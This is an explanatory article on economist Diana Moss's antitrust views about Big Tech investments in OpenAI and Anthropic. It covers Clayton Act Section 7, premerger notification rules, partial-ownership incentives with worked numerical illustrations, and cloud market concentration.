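# Diana Moss on Big Tech partnerships and investments in AI labs

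## Diana Moss, the three deals and the law on partial ownership

Diana Moss is an economist who specialises in antitrust, the US law that protects competition between companies. She directs competition policy at the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), a Washington think tank, and previously led the American Antitrust Institute, a nonprofit that argues for stronger enforcement. In late 2023 and early 2024, journalists asked her about a new kind of deal. Microsoft had backed OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, with about $13 billion, and Amazon and Google had backed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with $4 billion and $2 billion respectively. None of the investors bought the company it backed. Moss replied that partial ownership (holding a stake in a company, or a right to part of its earnings, without owning all of it) could still weaken competition. She said only a few sentences about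 the deals themselves, and most of her reasoning is in her wider work on mergers.

### Moss's work and outlook

Moss earned her doctorate at the Colorado School of Mines and worked from 1989 to 1994 as a private consultant on regulation and antitrust. According to a Federalist Society profile, she coordinated the analysis of competition in electricity mergers at the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission before joining the American Antitrust Institute in 2001. She was the institute's president from 2015 to 2023. AI is a small part of her work. Her Progressive Policy Institute staff page, *Diana Moss*, lists digital technology among several fields, including airlines, agriculture and healthcare, and her work in autumn 2026 dealt with a railway merger and credit scoring.

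Her best-known work on technology companies predates the AI deals. In *Competition in Digital Technology Markets*, Moss (2019) told a US Senate subcommittee that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft had made more than 700 acquisitions in 32 years, with Google and Microsoft accounting for nearly two thirds of them. Her institute had also counted the deals that companies reported to the government between 2001 and 2018 in the industry category that covers internet search and data processing. It found just under 240, of which the agencies challenged one in court, Google's purchase of the flight-data company ITA Software. The two counts cover different sets of deals, so they can't be combined to calculate how often the government challenged the five companies' acquisitions. Moss thought the enforcement record was weak, but she did not blame a lack of legal tools: "Enforcers have the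 tools, they just need to use them." She wanted courts to presume harm more readily when a dominant platform buys an emerging rival, and she wanted the agencies to re-examine completed deals.

In the same testimony, she told the senators that antitrust was "ill suited to address broader social policy concerns" about large technology companies, and she opposed sweeping breakups that did not remedy an identifiable harm to competition. Other tools, such as privacy regulation or rules on access to platforms, would have to handle the problems antitrust could not.

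This put her at odds with the neo-Brandeisians, or anti-monopolists, who ran US antitrust policy under President Biden. They take their name from the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis and see corporate power as a root of inequality and political decay as well as high prices. Writing in ProMarket after the 2024 election, Moss answered that antitrust is "law enforcement", or a "referee" in markets, and complained that the focus on Big Tech monopolies may have drained resources from other work. She noted that criminal cases against price-fixing cartels had fallen by about half under Biden compared with the average since 2000. She made the same criticism in an interview with The Atlantic, excerpted in the Progressive Policy Institute's *Moss in The Atlantic* (2026). She still supports forceful enforcement, and in September 2026 she was calling for the breakup of Live Nation and Ticketmaster.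 But her worry about the AI deals does not rest on a belief that big companies are inherently bad.

PPI takes money from corporations, individuals and foundations. According to the disclosure under her ProMarket article, no funder influenced the article. The disclosure lists three foundations and no corporations, so it does not show whether any company in the AI deals funds PPI.

### What the three investors received

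Training a large AI model takes enormous computing power, and most AI developers rent it from a cloud provider. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the cloud providers in these three deals, were both suppliers to the labs and investors in them. They also develop their own AI models.

The best evidence on the terms comes from a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), and a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The FTC shares the enforcement of US antitrust law with the Department of Justice. The sums in the table are the ones Nover gave in *Antitrust regulators zero in on AI* in early 2024, when Moss commented.

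| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $13 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Financial claim | Capped share of profit, plus revenue-sharing | Notes convertible into shares | Notes convertible into shares |
| Votes | Only on matters of investor protection | None | None |
| Lab's promised cloud spending | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |
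| Exclusive cloud role | Yes | No, "primary" provider | No |

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, a further sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. In return, it received extensive commercial rights, including an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI kept the same rights for itself, and the licence excluded some technology, including artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks). OpenAI also had to host all its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

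Microsoft got much less on governance. The 2023 agreement left strategy and daily management to a company that OpenAI's nonprofit parent controlled, and Microsoft could not appoint a director. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had allowed it to appoint one to the nonprofit's board, but it never did. However, Reid Hoffman sat on both Microsoft's and OpenAI's boards for more than three years before leaving OpenAI's in March 2023.

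Press accounts and official documents differ on what Microsoft stood to earn. GZERO Media's *Governments sniff around Microsoft’s OpenAI deal* reported that Microsoft would get about half of OpenAI's revenue until it had recovered its investment, and that it received this "instead of" equity. Nover, citing the Los Angeles Times, gave the same account. The FTC staff instead describe a claim on profit, reportedly capped at $92 billion, and treat revenue-sharing as a separate arrangement. The CMA decision is consistent with the staff's account. It describes investors' returns as capped at a multiple of their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit, and notes that Microsoft and OpenAI also shared revenue with each other from commercial use of OpenAI's technology. Microsoft therefore had a claim on profit as an investor and a claim on revenue as a business partner, and the press seems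 to have treated them as one. Neither official document confirms that Microsoft's share of revenue was half. The reported $92 billion cap is about seven times Microsoft's $13 billion investment, so Microsoft would still have an interest in OpenAI's success after recovering its money.

It is harder to tell whether Microsoft owned equity. FTC staff wrote in January 2025 that they knew of no public disclosure about the nature of Microsoft's ownership. But the CMA decision describes Microsoft as the largest investor in OpenAI's for-profit arm, under an agreement that gave members limited votes. This arrangement looks more like an ownership interest than a loan.

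Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic were simpler. Weber and Levesque explain in *Cloud service-AI partnerships* that both companies used convertible notes, a form of debt that turns into shares at the borrower's next funding round. FTC staff cite press reports from 2024 that both held non-voting shares. Google had also invested $550 million earlier in 2023, bringing its total to $2.55 billion. Amazon became Anthropic's main cloud provider, Anthropic agreed to train future models on Amazon's own chips, and Amazon could offer Claude to its cloud customers. Google also sold access to Claude through its cloud.

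Anthropic had promised to spend at least as much on each investor's cloud as that investor had invested, which FTC staff call "circular spending". One cloud provider in the study wrote internally that such a commitment carried little risk because, if its partner ran out of money, the provider could resell the equipment or use it itself. The stakes have since become far more valuable. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all still non-voting.

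### Altman's dismissal and return

Microsoft had little formal say in how OpenAI was run, but a boardroom crisis in November 2023 made people doubt that its influence was so limited. On 17 November the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, without telling Microsoft in advance. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI laboratory. On 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and the next morning Microsoft publicly confirmed that it would hire any of them who wanted to come. That evening OpenAI's management announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would leave. In December Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the board, a right it gave up in July 2024.

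Altman's firing can be read as evidence for or against Microsoft's control of OpenAI. Microsoft had no warning that the board would fire him, which would be unusual if it controlled the company. But the board's decision was reversed after four days, and Microsoft's open offer of jobs had made the staff's threat to leave credible. GZERO Media concluded that Microsoft had, if anything, come out with more power. The CMA referred more cautiously to Microsoft's "potentially important role" in Altman's return, and on 8 December it began looking into whether Microsoft's hold on OpenAI had grown.

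GZERO Media questioned Moss at that time. Nover's article followed in early 2024, a week after the FTC ordered all five companies to hand over information about the three deals. That order opened a 6(b) study, an inquiry that companies must answer but that is not itself a law enforcement case.

### What Section 7 covers

The main US law on acquisitions is Section 7 of the Clayton Act. It forbids a company to acquire "the whole or any part" of another's stock, share capital or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The words "any part" extend the law to minority stakes. Section 7 sets no minimum percentage and does not require the buyer to gain control. The words "may be" allow the government to act on a likely harm before it happens.

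Mitch Stoltz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told GZERO Media that the law covers "any amount of capital in a competitor". A stake in a customer or supplier can also violate Section 7, which is important here because the investors sell computing power to the labs. In 1957 the Supreme Court applied the section to the chemical company du Pont, which held 23% of General Motors and sold it paints and fabrics. Section 7 also applies to completed deals, and Moss had it in mind when she urged the agencies in 2019 to challenge completed technology mergers.

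The law exempts shares that a company buys "solely for investment" and does not use to lessen competition. The exemption is easier to claim for non-voting shares. But a cloud provider that supplies the lab, resells its models and competes with it would have more trouble than a pension fund showing that investment was its only purpose.

OpenAI's unusual structure makes little difference to how antitrust law applies. Moss told Nover that market power affects prices, quality and innovation in much the same way at nonprofits as at other organisations, and pointed out that universities and hospitals have faced antitrust scrutiny. Brian Albrecht, chief economist of the International Center for Law & Economics and a critic of the FTC's inquiry, is less worried than Moss but agreed that the arrangement enjoys no "special immunity". He argued that investments and partnerships have often received more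 leniency than mergers, and should.

### Reach, notification and control

Section 7 can apply to a deal even if the companies don't have to report it beforehand and the investor doesn't gain control. In public arguments about the deals, people often treat whether the law applies, whether the companies must report beforehand, and whether the investor gains control as a single question.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to file a premerger notice before certain larger deals close. Microsoft, Amazon and Google did not have to file when they first invested. According to Weber and Levesque, Microsoft did not report its investment because it did not amount to control under the act and because OpenAI, as a nonprofit, was exempt. Amazon and Google did not have to report their convertible notes until the notes turned into shares. Whether a deal must be reported does not determine whether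 it is lawful. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, said in January 2024 that partnerships that need no notice may still be anticompetitive.

Control means enough power over a company's strategic decisions for a deal to count as a merger, and its legal role varies by country. In a US case under Section 7, control is evidence about how much harm a stake could do, while in Britain it determines whether the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review the deal at all. The CMA recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect another company's policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is a controlling interest, which is outright legal control. Moving from a lower level to a higher one can also count as a merger. The CMA says there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto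 control, so it looks at how the companies deal with each other in practice as well as at their contracts.

Moss reminded GZERO Media that US companies doing business abroad are subject to competition law there. Microsoft publicly maintained that its $13 billion had not bought it functional control of OpenAI, because a nonprofit ran the business. Control was the central question in the UK, but in the US Microsoft could be right about control and still have to show that its stake was unlikely to lessen competition.

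## How a partial stake in an AI lab could weaken competition

In late 2023 Moss told GZERO Media that Microsoft's partial ownership of OpenAI could "soften" competition between the two companies. She said this could happen through voting rights "on either board", which would influence decisions, or through sharing sensitive information. The argument holds only if Microsoft and OpenAI are competitors, which she assumed, and if the stake gives at least one of them a reason or an opportunity to compete less hard.

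A few months later, Moss (2024) discussed another mechanism, the investor's own incentive, in *Is Merger Enforcement Keeping Up with the Cloud?* She argued that strategic partnerships in cloud computing may raise concerns about information sharing and "weaker competitive incentives" under guideline 11 of the 2023 US Merger Guidelines, and about coordination between rivals under guideline 3. The guidelines, which set out how the FTC and the Justice Department assess deals, are not law, but both agencies announced in February 2025 that they would keep using them, according to The Fashion Law's *Merger Guidelines*. Moss was discussing cloud partnerships in general, so applying her point to the AI labs is an inference.

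Only a short inference connects Moss's press remark to the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 11*, which addresses the same issue. It describes three ways a partial stake can lessen competition: the investor can influence the other company, lose some of its own incentive to compete, or gain access to confidential information.

### Do the investors and the labs compete?

Microsoft sells an AI assistant, Copilot, that competes with ChatGPT. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, cites figures for December 2025 in which ChatGPT had 75% of the US chatbot market, Copilot 9.4% and Google's Gemini almost 6%. Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, also cites a report that OpenAI undercut Microsoft's prices when selling to businesses. But Copilot uses OpenAI's technology, under the licence Microsoft received as part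 of the deal, so the two companies compete more for customers than to build the better model.

Google and Amazon are more straightforward rivals to Anthropic, because their own models are separate from Claude. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had also begun to compete with both investors in cloud infrastructure, where it had 2% of worldwide spending, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

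Moss's recorded comments on the Anthropic investments are only general. In October 2024, she noted in *In Search of a Competition Policy for the Digital Sector* that authorities were examining cloud providers' stakes in leading AI developers, but she did not analyse what Amazon or Google had received.

### Influence and information without a board vote

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board and few votes as an investor, so the voting rights Moss mentioned largely don't apply. But Guideline 11 also covers rights to observe board meetings or affect a company's ability to raise capital, and non-voting interests that let an investor "prevent, delay, or discourage important competitive initiatives". Microsoft had an observer on the board for about seven months. It was OpenAI's largest investor and exclusive cloud provider for much longer, so OpenAI had reason to take its wishes seriously.

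Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga* quotes the CMA as writing that Microsoft acknowledged it had been able to "materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019". That doesn't mean Microsoft used its influence to make OpenAI compete less, and OpenAI's later behaviour doesn't look submissive. It undercut Microsoft on price. According to press reports collected by the advocacy group NLPC, in June 2025 its leaders also considered filing an antitrust complaint against Microsoft. But considering a complaint also suggests that Microsoft did have influence, since a company free of that influence would have had little need to consider one.

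Confidential information can also reach an investor without a board seat. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the lab's models on Azure, and FTC staff later raised the concern that cloud partners could see sensitive technical and business information. Guideline 11 describes several ways this access could weaken competition. The investor could copy the lab's plans or launch a competing product first, or the two companies could coordinate more easily, a risk that guideline 3 also covers. The lab might then try less hard to innovate, because it would expect its investor to capture the benefit.

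Some of this sharing is necessary. Microsoft has to know something about a model to build products on it, and a cloud provider has to know roughly how much computing a customer will need. The risk is greater if the information reaches the people who set prices or plan competing products. Moss did not say whether she thought this had happened at Microsoft.

### Why an investor may compete less hard

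A stake in a rival can weaken an investor's incentive to compete, even if the investor has no influence over the rival and learns nothing confidential. A claim on the rival's earnings lets the investor recover some of the money it loses when a customer leaves for that rival.

The following example is an illustration, not Moss's own and not an estimate for any real deal. Suppose a firm earns $10 in profit from each customer. Half the customers it loses go to a rival that earns the same margin, and the rest go elsewhere. Each lost customer then brings the rival $5 on average. If the firm has a claim to 49% of the rival's profit, it recovers $2.45 of each $10 it loses. With a 10% claim, it recovers $0.50. The calculation is:

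Amount recovered = claim × share of lost customers who choose the rival × rival's profit per customer

The table applies the same assumptions to other stakes. For Amazon and Google, it uses the stakes they held in Anthropic when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. For Microsoft, it uses 20%, which is the share of OpenAI's profits that Microsoft is due through 2030, up to a cap, according to reports Barnett cites.

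| Claim on the rival's profit | Recovered per lost customer | Net loss per lost customer |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10.00 |
| 10% | $0.50 | $9.50 |
| 13.4% (Google in Anthropic) | $0.67 | $9.33 |
| 14.6% (Amazon in Anthropic) | $0.73 | $9.27 |
| 20% (Microsoft in OpenAI, reported) | $1.00 | $9.00 |
| 49% | $2.45 | $7.55 |
| 100% (full ownership) | $5.00 | $5.00 |

Suppose the firm could add a feature that costs $8 for each customer it keeps. Without a stake in the rival, the firm would add the feature, because losing the customer would cost $10. It would not do so with a 49% claim, because losing the customer would then cost only $7.55. With a 10% claim, it would still add the feature. Guideline 11 gives a similar example, in which a partial owner drops a new feature because the feature would reduce the value of its investment.

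The result depends heavily on where lost customers go, and also on the form of the claim. If people leaving Copilot chose other chatbots in proportion to those chatbots' December 2025 market shares, about 83% would go to ChatGPT, and a 49% claim would recover about $4.06. A claim on revenue pays straight away, but a claim on profit pays nothing while the rival is losing money, though the investor may still expect profits later.

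Microsoft argued in December 2023 that it was not an OpenAI shareholder (Bass and Nylen, 2023). This is a weak answer to the concern about incentives, because guideline 11 refers to profit through a "dividend or other revenue share". However, OpenAI has no comparable claim on Microsoft's earnings, so it has no similar financial reason to compete less aggressively with Microsoft.

The incentive also changes if the investor's claim ends once it has recovered its money, as the press described Microsoft's. If the investor is certain to be repaid eventually, an extra $2.45 today means $2.45 less at the end, so it gains only by getting its money sooner. If the final payment were five years away and the investor discounted future money at 10% a year, that gain would be worth about $0.93. If repayment were in doubt, the extra money would be worth more, because the investor might otherwise never receive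 it. Once the claim ended, the investor would again bear the full $10 loss.

The capped claim on profit that FTC staff described would continue after repayment. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic have no end date, so both companies have an incentive to protect Anthropic's value for as long as they own the shares.

### Control over computing power

The investors are also suppliers, which creates a different risk. A cloud provider with a stake in one lab might charge competing labs more for computing, give them later access to new chips or refuse to serve them. It could also promote its partner's models over others in its cloud store. Guideline 5 deals with mergers that increase a company's incentive to limit rivals' access to supplies or distribution. Moss applied it to mergers between companies at different levels of the cloud "stack", the layers of hardware and software that make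 up a cloud service.

Whether such a strategy is profitable depends on what the provider gives up. Suppose a provider earns $3 by supplying the computing for each customer of a competing lab. It cuts that lab off, and half the lab's customers move to the provider's partner, which earns $10 from each of them and buys its computing from the provider on the same terms. With a 49% claim on the partner's profit, the provider gives up $3 and gains $3.95 for each of the lab's original customers. With a 10% claim, it gains only $2, so it would do better to keep supplying the lab. But if the lab can easily move to another cloud, its customers have no reason to leave, and the provider loses the $3 and gains nothing.

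Opinion on the actual deals is divided. In a submission published by Article 19 (2024), a coalition of civil society groups told the CMA that such partnerships "distort competition" and asked it to intervene. The coalition cited the CMA's count of at least 90 partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued in *Comments to the UK Competition and Markets Authority Regarding the Amazon-Anthropic Partnership* (2024) that Amazon's deal did no harm and had helped competition. Bruegel's *The competitive relationship between cloud computing and generative AI* predicts that these relationships will increase competition and innovation, but warns that dominant suppliers may discriminate between customers or favour their own services.

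### How concentrated is the cloud market?

A lab that loses access to one cloud provider needs an alternative. In October 2024, Moss put Amazon's share of the cloud market at 31%, Microsoft's at 25% and Google's at 11%. She gave the market a concentration index of 1,750, just below the 1,800 above which US agencies consider a market highly concentrated.

This measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of every company's market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with many small companies scores close to zero. The three largest shares in Moss's figures contribute:

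31² + 25² + 11² = 961 + 625 + 121 = 1,707

Smaller companies account for the other 43 points, approximately. Moss presented these as US figures, but the source she cited gives worldwide shares. Many US customers would not consider a Chinese provider such as Alibaba, so the US market could be more concentrated than her index suggests.

The market now looks less concentrated. Haranas, using data from Synergy Research Group, reported shares of 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google in the third quarter of 2026. Their squares add up to 1,293, and the smaller companies bring the index to about 1,350. Some of the difference from Moss's figure probably comes from the data. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the three companies' combined share at 62% in the third quarter of 2024, while Moss's figures from the same year add up to 67%. But concentration also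 declined. In Synergy's data, the three largest shares' contribution to the index fell from 1,410 points in the third quarter of 2025 to 1,293 a year later.

These figures are only a rough guide to the labs' options. They cover cloud infrastructure as a whole, while a lab training a large model needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which many smaller providers may not have. The index also treats all companies as independent, so it counts Anthropic as a separate cloud competitor even though Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of it.

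### The nonprofit defence

Moss replied to Nover that nonprofits can use market power much as other organisations do. This answers only part of the nonprofit defence, because it doesn't address Microsoft's claim that it lacked control.

OpenAI's structure has little effect on Microsoft's incentives, because Microsoft is a for-profit company and can gain from OpenAI's success whoever runs OpenAI. The defence has also become less relevant since 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit keeps some governance rights.

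### The case for leaving the partnerships alone

The illustration above gives some support to Brian Albrecht's view that investments deserve more leniency than mergers. A full owner recovers $5 for each lost customer, about twice as much as an investor with a 49% claim and ten times as much as one with a 10% claim. An investor without control also can't order the lab to raise its prices. Albrecht told Nover that the FTC's inquiry had "a flavor of 'we need to do something, and this is something.'" His argument is strongest for small stakes with few other ties and weaker for these deals, in which the investor also supplies the computing and sells the lab's models.

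Barnett makes a more detailed case, although he calls his analysis tentative because the market is young. He thinks the partnerships divide the work efficiently, because the labs are good at developing models and the cloud companies have the money and data centres to train and run them. Venture capital funds may be unwilling to risk such large sums, and a lab with little revenue can't easily sell shares to the public. He argues that OpenAI might still be a little-known startup without Microsoft, which helped it overtake Google, whose researchers had invented much of the underlying technology.

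He therefore wants critics to show that a lab could have raised the money and entered the market about as quickly in some other way. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* raises the possibility that Microsoft would have put the money into its own AI systems if the authorities had barred it from investing. That might have left OpenAI weaker, but it could also have given the market another independent model. Instead of banning an investment, regulators could also allow the funding but restrict exclusivity or the flow of confidential information.

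Barnett also reads Microsoft's investments in other model developers, including Mistral and Inflection, as a hedge by a company that doesn't know which technology will succeed. Guideline 11 suggests a less favourable reading, in which an investor with stakes in several competing labs gains less when one takes business from another, and so may prefer that they compete less aggressively. Both readings can be true, and the size of each stake and the rights attached to it determine which matters more.

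His best evidence concerns exclusivity. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in return for a right of first refusal, and it gave up that right in October. OpenAI has since bought computing from Google and CoreWeave, among others. It had also licensed its chatbot to Apple in 2024. These changes make it hard to argue that Microsoft keeps rivals from using OpenAI's technology or selling it computing. But they came after Moss's press remarks and after regulators had begun examining the deal, so they don't show that the original terms were harmless. The incentive problem also remains, because Microsoft can profit from OpenAI's sales whichever cloud OpenAI uses.

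## Why investments draw less merger review than takeovers

US agencies learn of most large mergers from the notices that the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires, and the companies usually have to wait 30 days after filing before they can close the deal. The minimum deal size for filing was $119.5 million in 2024 and is now $133.9 million (Snyder, 2026, *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement*). Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI was nearly 100 times the current minimum, and Google's $2 billion investment in Anthropic was about 15 times. The form of what the investors bought, rather than its size, can explain why they didn't have to file.

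### Which investments need a notice

The FTC's premerger rules cover a purchase of shares only if the shares let the holder vote for the company's directors. An investor can therefore buy non-voting shares at any price without filing. An investor can also buy a convertible note without filing, even if the note could later become voting shares. Converting the note counts as a new acquisition, and the investor may have to file first.

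Partnerships and limited liability companies don't have ordinary shares, so a different test applies. An investor has to file only if it gains control, meaning a right to at least half of the profits, or to at least half of the assets if the business closes down. An investor with a 49% interest doesn't have to file, even if that interest cost billions.

| What the investor receives | When a large purchase needs a notice | Known use in the three deals |
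|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | Before the purchase, unless an exemption applies | None |
| Non-voting shares | Only if they later convert into voting shares | Amazon and Google in Anthropic |
| Convertible notes | Only before conversion into voting shares | Amazon and Google in Anthropic |
| Interest in a partnership or limited liability company | If it carries a right to half or more of the profits, or of the assets on closure | Probably Microsoft in OpenAI |

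If Amazon's and Google's notes converted directly into non-voting shares, the conversion didn't require notice either. So the two companies could have gone from lending Anthropic money to owning more than a quarter of it without filing.

Microsoft's case is harder to check. OpenAI's for-profit arm had "members" with limited votes, as a limited liability company does, so the test would be whether Microsoft had a right to half of the profits or assets. The reported cap on Microsoft's profit doesn't give a percentage, and the "half" in press reports referred to revenue. Weber and Levesque may well be right that Microsoft lacked control under the act, but the public record doesn't include the profit or asset share needed to confirm it. The test also leaves out any influence Microsoft had as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

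### What the agencies lose without a notice

A deal that needs no notice can still violate Section 7, and the agencies sometimes investigate such deals. In August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license the technology of Character.AI, a chatbot company, and to hire its founders and other staff. Google bought no shares, so the act didn't apply. The Justice Department investigated anyway, under both Biden and Trump, though it has brought no case.

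When a deal isn't reported, the agencies get no waiting period to examine it and no company documents about it. By the time they act, the money and technology may have changed hands. Companies had reported seven of the eight deals the FTC challenged in 2025. This is partly because large takeovers usually have to be reported, but it also suggests that the agencies rely heavily on companies' reports to find cases.

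Snyder, an economist at Yale, considers this a minor obstacle for the biggest technology companies, because the press covers their deals closely. Everyone in the industry did know about the three AI investments, but press coverage is a poor substitute for the contracts. In January 2025, more than five years after Microsoft first invested, FTC staff knew of no public disclosure about the nature of its ownership.

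Moss has proposed a change to the notice rules, though it wouldn't have covered these deals. *Anticipating the Next Generation of Powerful Digital Players*, her January 2022 paper with Hummel, recommended lower reporting thresholds for digital companies. Moss and Hummel were worried about small takeovers, and cited an FTC study of purchases by Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft in which about 65% of the deals were worth less than $25 million. A lower threshold would alert the agencies to more of these, but a $4 billion convertible note would still need no notice. To cover the AI investments, the rules would have to count non-voting and convertible interests, or set the profit-share threshold below half.

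A more recent reform had the same limitation. In February 2025 the agencies began requiring companies to include more information in each notice, but this did not affect investors who had no duty to file. A federal court in Texas struck down the new requirements a year later.

### Moss's comparison of investments and acquisitions

Moss told Nover that authority over partial ownership matters because investments are so common in AI. According to Nover's paraphrase, Moss's research covered three decades and found that "the percentage of investments in AI" was about three times the figure for acquisitions. She thought this revealed a lot about how companies approach AI.

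It is not clear what the percentages are percentages of. The most natural reading is that AI accounted for a larger share of all investments than of all acquisitions. If 30 of every 100 investments and 10 of every 100 acquisitions involved AI, the ratio would be three. But it would still be three if there were many more acquisitions than investments, or many fewer, as these invented figures show:

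| All investments | All acquisitions | AI investments (30%) | AI acquisitions (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 30 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 10 |

In the second row, companies buy AI businesses more than three times as often as they invest in them. Moss may instead have meant that about three quarters of AI deals were investments and one quarter were acquisitions, which would describe much more directly how companies approach AI.

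The dataset would settle this, but Nover's article doesn't name it. Moss and Hummel's 2022 report counts acquisitions and has no figure for AI's share of investments, and neither does the study of acquisitions Moss published in October 2024, several months after she spoke to Nover. Until the source is found, the ratio is weak evidence. Even on the most favourable reading, it doesn't show that companies chose investments to avoid merger review. Most young companies take money from several investors and are sold at most a few times, so investments would probably outnumber acquisitions in a new industry even if there were no antitrust law.

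### How often the agencies challenge digital deals

Moss's October 2024 study is much better documented. Using Crunchbase, a database of company deals, she found almost 280 AI-related acquisitions between 2005 and 2023 by the largest cloud providers and by companies that specialise in AI, including Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. The pace picked up around 2011 and peaked in 2018–2019, four or five years after total acquisitions by the five largest technology companies peaked.

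Moss then examined enforcement using the agencies' annual reports to Congress for 2001–2022. Her figures for digital businesses cover one industry category, web search portals and data processing. The challenge rate is the share of deals assigned to an agency for review that it then contests as illegal. A second request is an agency's demand for more information after its first look at a deal.

| | Digital category | All sectors |
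|---|---|---|
| Second requests | 25% | About 20% |
| Challenges | 3.6% | 15% |

The agencies examined digital deals more often than average but challenged them about a quarter as often. If both rates have the same base, challenges equaled roughly one-seventh of second requests in the digital category, compared with three-quarters across all sectors. So the challenge rate was low because the agencies usually let deals go ahead after asking questions, not because they failed to notice them.

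In her March 2024 article, Moss put the digital challenge rate at only 2%. She used a slightly different name for the category, but the industry code, 518, is the same, and the all-sector average is again about 15%. The visible difference is that the article's data end in 2021 and the later study's end in 2022. The agencies brought three major challenges to digital mergers in 2022, so the extra year may explain the later study's higher rate, although Moss doesn't say whether any of the three fell into this category.

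One case could make that much difference if the category is small. Suppose the agencies had reviewed 54 deals by 2021 and challenged one, a rate of just under 2%. Reviewing and challenging one more deal in 2022 would raise the rate to 3.6%. The gap between 2% and 3.6% therefore shouldn't be read as a trend, though the gap between either figure and 15% is harder to dismiss.

All these rates cover only deals that companies reported. An investment that needs no notice is left out of both the number of challenges and the total number of deals, so the rates don't directly measure how the agencies treat the AI partnerships. They do show how the agencies treated digital takeovers, which an investor would want to know when choosing between a takeover and a stake.

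### A "bug" or a "feature"

Moss asks whether this low rate is a "bug" or a "feature" and doesn't choose between them.

The small number of merger challenges could mean that the agencies missed mergers that helped large companies build market power, perhaps because they lacked expertise or believed too readily that the mergers would lead to better products. The remedy would then be stronger merger control. It could also mean that the agencies examined the deals closely and were right to allow them. Few challenges might be normal in a young, fast-growing industry, and Moss thinks this is probably one reason the United States overtook Europe in digital technology. But in that case the government would have to rely more on monopoly cases against companies that later abused their position.

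Her evidence is mixed. She cites a study, co-written by Brian Albrecht, which found that markups in search and data processing rose between 1980 and 2016 while fewer new companies entered. That fits the bug explanation, but digital companies have also been unusually productive, which fits the feature explanation better. Moss hoped that the FTC's case over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp would help settle the matter, but so far it hasn't. In November 2025 the judge ruled for Meta, Facebook's parent, without deciding whether the purchases were harmful, because the FTC had not proved that Meta currently held a monopoly. The FTC has appealed.

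The feature explanation is much weaker for the AI investments because it depends on the agencies having examined the deals and found them acceptable, and they conducted no premerger review of these investments. This is an inference from Moss's argument, which she made about mergers.

Her three proposals reflect her uncertainty. She wants the next administration to appoint an expert commission to work out which mix of antitrust, regulation and privacy law would best protect competition and innovation. She wants the agencies to study past digital mergers, including ones they investigated but didn't challenge, to see whether prices rose or quality fell. She also wants new guidance on merger remedies, since the FTC's was 12 years old and the Justice Department had withdrawn its own in 2022.

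The second proposal would do the most to answer the bug-or-feature question, because it would show what happened after the agencies allowed deals to proceed. None of the three proposals would require companies to report minority investments.

### Did strict review encourage investments?

Albrecht explained the deals differently. He told Nover that any large technology company now had to worry about the FTC when it made a major decision, and "that makes investments relatively more attractive than acquisitions." If he is right, strict review of takeovers pushes companies towards deals that the agencies are less likely to see in advance. Albrecht added that the FTC's inquiry might show that the difference in treatment was smaller than the companies hoped.

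A buyer watching other companies' deals would have had more reason to avoid a takeover than Moss's 3.6% challenge rate implies. Her data for that rate end in 2022, and deals can also fail without a challenge. Moss's two 2026 papers, *Charting a Center-Left Course For Antitrust Enforcement* and *"Anti-Monopoly" Antitrust Enforcement*, don't cover the AI partnerships, but they compare merger enforcement under five administrations. Biden's had the lowest rate of challenges and the highest rate of abandoned deals. Long investigations led companies to give up before the government filed a complaint, as Amazon did in January 2024 when it dropped its purchase of the robot vacuum maker iRobot.

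The timing only partly fits Albrecht's explanation. AI acquisitions peaked in 2018–2019 and Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, both before Biden took office, so the stricter approach can't have caused either. It could have influenced the much larger investments of 2023, but there were other reasons not to attempt a takeover. Microsoft, for example, could not have bought OpenAI without the consent of OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

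### Enforcement under the 2023 guidelines

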